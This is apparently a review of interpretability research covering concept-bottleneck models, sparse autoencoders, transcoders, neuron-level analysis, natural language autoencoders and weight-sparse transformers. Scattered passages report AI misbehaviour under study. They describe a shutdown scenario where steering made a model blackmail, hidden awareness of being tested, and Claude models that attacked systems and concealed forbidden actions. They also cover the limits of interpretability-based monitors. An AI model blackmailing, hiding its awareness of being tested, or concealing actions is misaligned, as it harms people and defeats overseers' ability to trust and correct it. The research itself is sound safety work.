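### Reports on similar training text

Steerling can retrieve the chunks of its training text that are most similar to each chunk it writes. The software averages the model's internal vectors over the written chunk, and a small network converts the average into the format used by an index of all 11 billion training chunks. A search of the index then returns the closest matches.

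The results show which training texts are similar to the model's output, but not which ones caused it. If Steerling writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the search might return an encyclopedia article that states this. But the model could have learned the fact from thousands of other pages, and might have written the same sentence without that article in its training data. Finding out would require retraining the model without the article, or estimating the effect of doing so, which Madsen and colleagues consider impractical at this scale. A false statement could also have come from a mixture of texts that look nothing like it.

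Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim causal influence. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), is less careful and says the model can "trace any token it generates" to its training data. The reports also don't meet the paper's requirement that similarity scores come from the model's own encoder. The index was made with a different model's vectors, so a match partly reflects similarity as measured by that other model. The reports could still help someone find a source to check.

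### What the reports leave out

The concept layer shows which concepts were active, but not why. The 32 transformer layers that compute the activations are as opaque as those of an ordinary language model. If "court orders" has an activation of 0.9 in a sentence about cooking, the reported activations don't explain the mistake.

Topics are also limited as explanations. If Steerling completes "17 + 26 =" with "43", a concept such as "addition" might explain why the answer is a number, but it would presumably support "42" about as much. The transformer does the calculation that favours "43", and the result may reach the output through unnamed concepts or the remainder. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of concepts mostly covers topics and suggest that later versions could be hierarchical and adaptive.

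They also claim only that inherent interpretability is "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", not that people can understand the whole model. This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that the transformer is opaque, but it doesn't answer doubts about the labels. One of their five conditions is that the cards are accurate, and they have only partly tested this.

### What the concepts cost

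Guide Labs tested whether building concepts into a language model makes it less capable, and whether any penalty grows with size. It trained left-to-right and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion weights. A model's loss, its average prediction error, falls roughly as a power of the computing used to train it. Loss fell faster with computing in the models with concepts, where the exponent was −0.070 instead of −0.060 for left-to-right models and −0.072 instead of −0.053 for diffusion models.

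A more negative exponent means faster improvement, but it doesn't show that concepts help, because the same list of concepts takes up about 89 per cent of the weights in the smallest model and 4 per cent in Steerling. The smallest models are therefore at a disadvantage that shrinks as models get larger. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the penalty is a small, fixed offset. They expect the concept layer's share of the weights to fall below 1 per cent in frontier models, but that assumes the list stays the same length, and they hope to extend it to millions of concepts.

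The computing budgets listed for the experiments differ by a factor of about 50, or 31 for the models with concepts, although the paper describes them as spanning three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

They also report that models become more interpretable as they grow. All four of their measures improved with more compute: how accurately the model predicts concepts, how separate the named and unnamed parts are, the concepts' share of the logit, and the match between concepts and their top tokens. But training directly rewards the first three, so the improvement may mostly show that larger models are better at meeting their training targets. Steerling scored slightly lower than predicted on the concepts' share (0.876 instead of 0.915) and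 on the match with top tokens (3.77 instead of 3.87).

The next table compares the average benchmark scores, in per cent, of Steerling and open models of similar size. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
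| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scored about 11 per cent below the other models' average, close to the 10 per cent that Madsen and colleagues give. After instruction training, the gap was about 26 per cent. Some of the gap must come from using less computing, but the other models also had different training data, and the controlled comparisons stop at 5 billion weights. The table therefore can't show how much the concepts reduce performance at Steerling's size. All of these models are far smaller than frontier systems, so any estimate of the reduction at that scale is an extrapolation.

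### Steering with concepts

If a concept's vector means what its card describes, adding more of it should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts. The Mistral model gave each piece of writing two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

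| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced worse writing. After the main training, steering could not activate about a third of the concepts at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a failure of validity, since the model had not been trained with added concept vectors. They therefore trained it on about 400 million tokens with concept labels for individual words, rewarding it for activating the added concept and writing words typical of it. Steering then almost matched prompting on the combined score, but the prompting score comes from the earlier version, and the later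 one may also respond better to prompts.

The effect of this kind of steering can't be predicted exactly, unlike the effect in the "injunction" example. Guide Labs adds the vector inside the transformer, before the concept layer, so its effect passes through the opaque layers.

### An outside test on medical triage

Outside researchers Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing Steerling's concepts could correct its mistakes, in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave it descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent help. It caught 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts most associated with that type of danger, based on how the concepts' activations differed between caught and missed cases. They then set those concepts to new values.

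Surprisingly, the best result from setting these concepts to a fixed level came from switching them off, which corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, but the difference was not statistically significant. Setting the chosen concepts to high values seen in successful cases did little better, correcting 19 and spoiling 24.

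The test put Steerling at a disadvantage in some ways. Most concepts on the Atlas list are unrelated to medicine, although Basu and colleagues describe them as medical, and the list may have lacked concepts needed for some cases. They also classified the answers by keyword search, which could have misclassified some. Still, a user who wants to correct a wrong answer needs more than an exact account of one logit. Whether Steerling recommends urgent care depends on many tokens, and each one it writes goes back through the transformer and affects the next.

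They also tested an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and compared its activations in caught and missed cases to find a direction to add inside the network. Adding it at high strength corrected 19 of 79 misses and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. In this test, a direction found after training worked better than Steerling's built-in concepts, though it still left 76 per cent of the misses uncorrected.

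## Explaining the internals of an ordinary language model after training

Most language models have no built-in concepts like Steerling's, so researchers have to look for meaningful parts in the finished network, work known as mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it as producing causal explanations that an experiment could prove false. This is the strongest form of post-hoc explanation, because anyone with the model can change the part an explanation describes and see whether the output changes as predicted. Such experiments have confirmed what some parts do on particular prompts, but there is much less evidence for general descriptions of what they do.

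### More features than neurons

Each layer of a transformer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains the neurons, then transforms the vector at each position. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated, which makes it hard to explain a model by looking at what activates each neuron. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

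The usual explanation has been superposition. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this means a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "Texas" or "French text". This works only if few features are active at once.

Suppose two neurons must represent three features. The network could assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. To read a feature, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the results. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative ones gives the right answer. If the first two features are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears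 at half strength. The first neuron looks polysemantic because all three features change its activation.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. For example, two neurons could represent two features as directions that are exactly at right angles to each other but don't line up with either neuron. Each neuron would then respond to both features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, researchers need to find the feature directions instead of reading neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions from the model's activations. It converts an activation vector x into a set of feature activations f:

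f = g(W(x − b) + c)

W, b and c are learned numbers, and g traditionally sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training makes this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty for using features. If λ is 0.1, a feature with an activation of 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty, so using it reduces the total loss only if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.2.

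The training objective does not reward features for being understandable to people. Someone has to label them afterwards, usually by looking at the passages that activate each feature most. OpenAI researchers who automated this labelling for neurons warned that a label can predict when a neuron is active but describe only something correlated with what the neuron does.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues tested how much training contributes to an autoencoder's performance. They froze part of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. When they replaced the language model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the frozen versions damaged the model's predictions only modestly more than fully trained ones did. Another version, which could adjust its random directions slightly, closely matched the fully trained autoencoders and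 sometimes beat them. The researchers also used only five features to predict properties of a text, and the frozen versions scored 3 to 8 per cent lower than the fully trained ones.

Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Image classifiers have the same problem, since hundreds of meaningless "concepts" can support an accurate prediction. An individual feature may still be real, but showing that requires separate evidence for that feature.

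### Tracing a circuit

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one layer, but not how the model gets from that state to the next. A transcoder imitates an MLP's computation by using a few active features to predict the MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, features can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributed to the others and to the answer. A small part of the graph that accounts for one behaviour is called a circuit.

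The best-known example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers found that a "Texas" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku activated before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the philosophers Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld treat this kind of intervention as the best available standard for checking an explanation. The graph of features came from the transcoder, but the new answer came from the original model, so a bad transcoder would tend to predict effects that never appeared.

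A transcoder can match the model's behaviour but misrepresent the steps behind it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows this on a toy network that works with true-or-false values and whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder rewrote multi-step calculations as sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

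Suppose a network turns a city into its state at layer 5 and the state into its capital at layer 10. A faithful transcoder would use one feature for Dallas and another for Texas. But a single cross-layer feature for Dallas could write "Texas" into layer 5 and "Austin" into layer 10. This would produce the same outputs with one active feature instead of two, so the penalty would usually be lower. The graph would then show a single step from Dallas to Austin, with no Texas feature to replace, so readers would have no reason to try the experiment that exposes the mistake.

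The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary. The ICML paper reports that cross-layer transcoders and transcoders trained on one layer at a time sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

### Steering a feature

Researchers can steer features found after training in much the same way as Steerling's concepts, and the effects can be large. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When researchers added a statement suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to lower the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing that refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

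This is strong evidence that the feature helps the model withhold answers to such questions. Showing that it has the same role when the model writes a refusal in its own words would require a separate test.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a simple example of how labels go wrong. When asked for the colour of grass, a model activated two features that both seemed to mean "green", because they responded to similar passages and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected to later features about colour codes. When researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

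The label "green" had failed a test, and the narrower label "green in colour codes" correctly predicted the result of a new one. Predictions like this make a post-hoc account verifiable, but one success supports only a claim about one prompt. Supporting a general label requires correct predictions on varied prompts, including some where the label predicts no effect.

The usual labels are poor at identifying which of several similar features affects a model's answer. Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar features, with only one feature in each group affecting the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given the passages that activated each feature most. Adding the words each feature promoted and the later features it connected to improved the score to 0.355.

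A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because other features may do the same job. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that switching off a single cross-layer transcoder feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

Adding a feature tests something different from removing it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Researchers turned up several features related to desperation, and only one made the model blackmail someone. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but to show that it caused a particular case, researchers would have to find it active in a model that was already blackmailing someone, suppress it, and see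 the behaviour stop.

### Returning to neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits of neurons with circuits of autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They measured m, the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation:

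faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

"Nothing" means every part of the model is set to its average value. Completeness applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing, 3.8 for the circuit and 0.2 for the rest, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

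Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing and needed only about a hundredth as many units. With a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 were enough to match the autoencoders' nearly perfect scores. Using neurons also introduces no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts.

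They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state, so "Austin" did depend on them. Steering five of the six groups changed the top answer as expected, but steering the group labelled "state" did not change it. The researchers chose how strongly to steer each group, from −4 to 4 times its normal activation, and extreme settings may produce states that the model never reaches on its own.

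Changing the strength of one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. This supports the description "say a capital" better than the Dallas question alone, although all 50 questions had the same form.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata helped find the circuit that first convinced many researchers of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons.

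On this view, a neuron's apparently unrelated functions develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, but a researcher looking for a connection between two functions can often find one. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how heavily weak activations are weighted and what counts as one function.

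A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the descriptions more directly by giving them to a language model and asking whether each neuron would be active in a passage. The model was right 95 per cent of the time, but the comparison was with random text, and telling a passage about Colorado from random text is easier than telling it from one about Utah. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

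They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's expert blocks (groups of neurons it selects for each token) increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. That leaves 320 neurons per layer to explain for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit on added error to 23 models. The share of neurons needed was smaller in larger models, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in the Gemma 3 family. But there was still more to explain in the largest Gemma model, which needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

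In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the J-lens, a tool for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, to interpret what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled, and its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

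One of their neurons adds the name "John" on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by what it adds. An older automatic description of the neuron doesn't mention John. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several such criteria to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, and that a unit can meet one but not another. The 1 per cent figure therefore doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

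The neuron results support dropping the substitute network more strongly than they support trusting the labels. A circuit of neurons can't include a part that exists only in a transcoder, but people still label the neurons after training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

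### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation vector where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description of it.
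2. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to produce the original vector.

Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. They then train together, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstructed vector is closer to the original. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries, because the two copies could otherwise develop a code that no person could read.

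The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. If h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, it is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If an autoencoder has an average error of 3, and always guessing h̄ would give an average error of 10, the autoencoder scores 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. Each autoencoder reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

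The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as Russian, which led researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. In another case, while Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

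Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score can't show whether a description is true. For example, a description might read "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. The score might barely change if the second half, which describes what the state does, were deleted or replaced with a false claim in similar words.

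Šekrst and Geld ran no new experiments and instead reinterpret Anthropic's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. It worsened more when they removed true claims than false ones, and more when the false claims were related to the text than when they were unrelated. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that descriptions are rewarded for being close to the right topic. The results were noisy. All the claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

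They have a similar objection to one of Anthropic's main uses of the tool, detecting when a model believes that someone is testing it but doesn't say so. Researchers made prompts more realistic, compared tests with real use, and steered the model towards or away from this belief. The tool's measure of test awareness changed as expected each time, but a state that meant only "this prompt looks artificial" could have changed in the same way. The experiments are therefore better evidence that some relevant state exists than that it is a belief.

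Šekrst and Geld propose applying the "mouse" test to claims about what a state does. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstructed vector, the score is not evidence for the claim. If the vector changes, researchers can use the difference to steer the model and check the claim against the model's behaviour.

This criticism of the reconstruction score is right, and it matters because *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the score is still the main criterion for users of these tools. It applies less to the auditing results, because an agent succeeds in those tests by finding the planted problem, whatever the score. Anthropic's researchers also say that training doesn't directly reward faithfulness, and they advise treating descriptions as hypotheses. Such hypotheses are much harder to check when a real model may be hiding something, because nobody knows the right answer.

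Later work has made the false claims easier to measure. Dan Mossing, who helped develop the original method, co-wrote *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tests whether the descriptions reveal that a model has made something up or followed a misleading hint. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims and let the tool use several layers at once. All their test results improved early in training, but longer training could make some worse, as we might expect if reconstruction and accuracy are different goals.

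In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training goal from predicting a single activation to modeling the whole range of activations that would fit a description. In three families of open models, this slowed the growth of invented details without making the descriptions less useful. Anthropic, however, had found that the rate of invented details stayed flat during training, so the problem may vary between models.

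### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it no longer concentrates on fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

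One reason is that fully explaining a model's internals has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text has been easier. Another is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

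A tool can help with such an investigation even if nobody can explain the whole model. Investigators can use a description to find a suspicious prompt or a bad batch of training data, then check that lead directly, as they did with the language-switching problem. Monitoring a model in use is harder, because there may be no time to check each description before the model acts. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

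## OpenAI's transformers with most weights set to zero

A neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others, which is one reason its circuits are hard to trace after training. In November 2025, OpenAI released small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers traced several simple behaviours through these models step by step, and one of their explanations predicted a failure that they then observed. But a later replication found that their method for extracting circuits can produce small, readable circuits that misdescribe the model.

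### Training with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper by Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI, describes models similar to GPT-2 that learned to predict Python code. Their training follows the usual procedure, except that after each update the software keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps half of the entries 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, they become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

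Training starts with all the weights and usually sets most of them to zero gradually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left. At many points in the network, the models also keep only the largest quarter of their activations. One large table remains dense. For each token, it holds a score for every possible next token. These scores go straight to the output, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which.

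With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. The researchers therefore hoped to see less superposition.

### Finding the smallest circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it has to choose a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. In others, it has to choose one closing bracket or two for a list, or track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

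A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one number and writes another therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find the circuit for a task, the pruning program gives each node a switch, called a mask. If the switch is on, the node keeps its activation. If it is off, the program replaces the activation with the node's average over the training text. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the switches to minimise

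task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

If c is 0.0001, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.0001. A switch that is either fully on or fully off has no slope for the optimiser to follow, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target loss was usually 0.15, the loss a model would have if it always gave the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

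On average, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that were about equally good at predicting Python. The circuits are also sufficient: they still do the task when every node outside them is fixed at its average. Sufficiency is weak evidence on its own, because the pruning program selects for it, so the researchers also tested whether the circuits are necessary. When they removed only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task got much worse.

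### Closing a string

The simplest circuit they describe closes strings, and it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses an attention head, which compares a number at the current position (the query) with a number at each earlier position (the key). The head turns the products into weights that add up to 1, then copies a weighted average of a third set of numbers, the values. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains the circuit in four steps:

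1. The opening quotation mark writes to the residual stream, using one channel for single marks and another for double marks.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. It finds the opening mark and copies its type.
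4. The copied number raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions. The opening mark gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or about 0.94. If the type is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.94 or −0.94, which is enough to tell the two kinds of mark apart.

The researchers tested whether the query could be treated as a constant across the whole training distribution. Fixing the query raised the model's loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant preserves most of the query's effect. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some nodes, but not all, had the same meaning throughout the training text.

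### Counting brackets

To close a list, the model has to know whether the list is inside another one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a circuit that estimates this by averaging:

1. Each opening bracket writes a signal to the residual stream.
2. An attention head in layer 2 gives every token so far about the same weight, so its output is the average of this signal over the whole text.
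3. A head in layer 4 works as a threshold. If the average is high enough, it raises the logit for two closing brackets.

An average is a poor way to count opening brackets, because it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model closes a list with two brackets only if the average is above 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, a flat list has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and the model will close it with only one bracket.

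The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full, unpruned model. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a code comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and it did. These predictions are the best evidence in the paper because they concerned unfamiliar inputs and tests on the full model could have proved them wrong. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which may be because they use a similar average, though there could be another reason.

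The description of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and the six channels it includes have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit for remembering a variable's type has only 100 such connections, but the researchers think it may still be hard to understand without examples of the task. In this circuit, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers interpreted only three of the 20 circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

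### What sparsity costs

Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. The researchers could improve both circuit size and capability by widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which allows more possible arrangements of connections. But they had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

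Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the parts of the chip that could handle scattered weights. Better software would help, but the researchers think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

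OpenAI suggests training sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that also occur in larger models. Another option is to study a narrow behaviour, such as deception or refusal, instead of everything a model does. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in its small models.

### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could help explain an existing dense one. The researchers tried this with bridges, small translators between the two models' activations. They put one before each attention and MLP block and trained the bridges and the sparse model together. Training rewards accurate translations. It also starts processing the text in one model, translates the activations, and finishes in the other. It then penalizes any difference between the resulting output and the dense model's.

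In one test, a dense model was given a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers found the channel for quotation type in the sparse model, worked out how it would change for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, which made a line beginning with "return" resemble one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers. The edits show that the bridges found relevant information in the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one.

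Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model instead. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B both have many zeros. Each unit between A and B then connects to only a few inputs and outputs, so researchers can switch it off separately. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and fine-tuned the result. Its loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch on more than 100 times as much text.

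Their comparison also raises doubt about whether the circuits are necessary for the model's performance. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits they found in the weight-sparse model hardly reduced its performance, or even improved it. But that model kept about a third of its weights, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues chose the nodes by estimating each one's effect, without learned masks. The result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's test, though it suggests that sparse training alone doesn't guarantee good circuits.

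### Circuits that misdescribe the model

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He trained two-layer models on simple English stories and tested them on three tasks: choosing a pronoun to match a name, choosing one in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. He mostly reproduced the main result. The three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but only two of them did on the punctuation task, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

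Drori then checked whether the circuits matched the full model. He began with a nonsense task in which the correct next word after "when Leo went to the woods," was "is", but after the same words about Rita it was "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for something the full model doesn't do.

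Some nodes also had different roles before and after pruning. In one circuit, a node detected questions and lowered the logit of the question mark. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. Another node responded to female names in the circuit and to male names in the full model. Pruning could also remove a step. When the full model predicted a pronoun, one attention head attended mainly to the name, but in the circuit it gave every token equal weight. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were strong on names and weak everywhere else.

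The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him". Pruning used only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could do equally well by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. For "when Leo went to the shop, Alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right 81 per cent of the time on sentences where the names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits used the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

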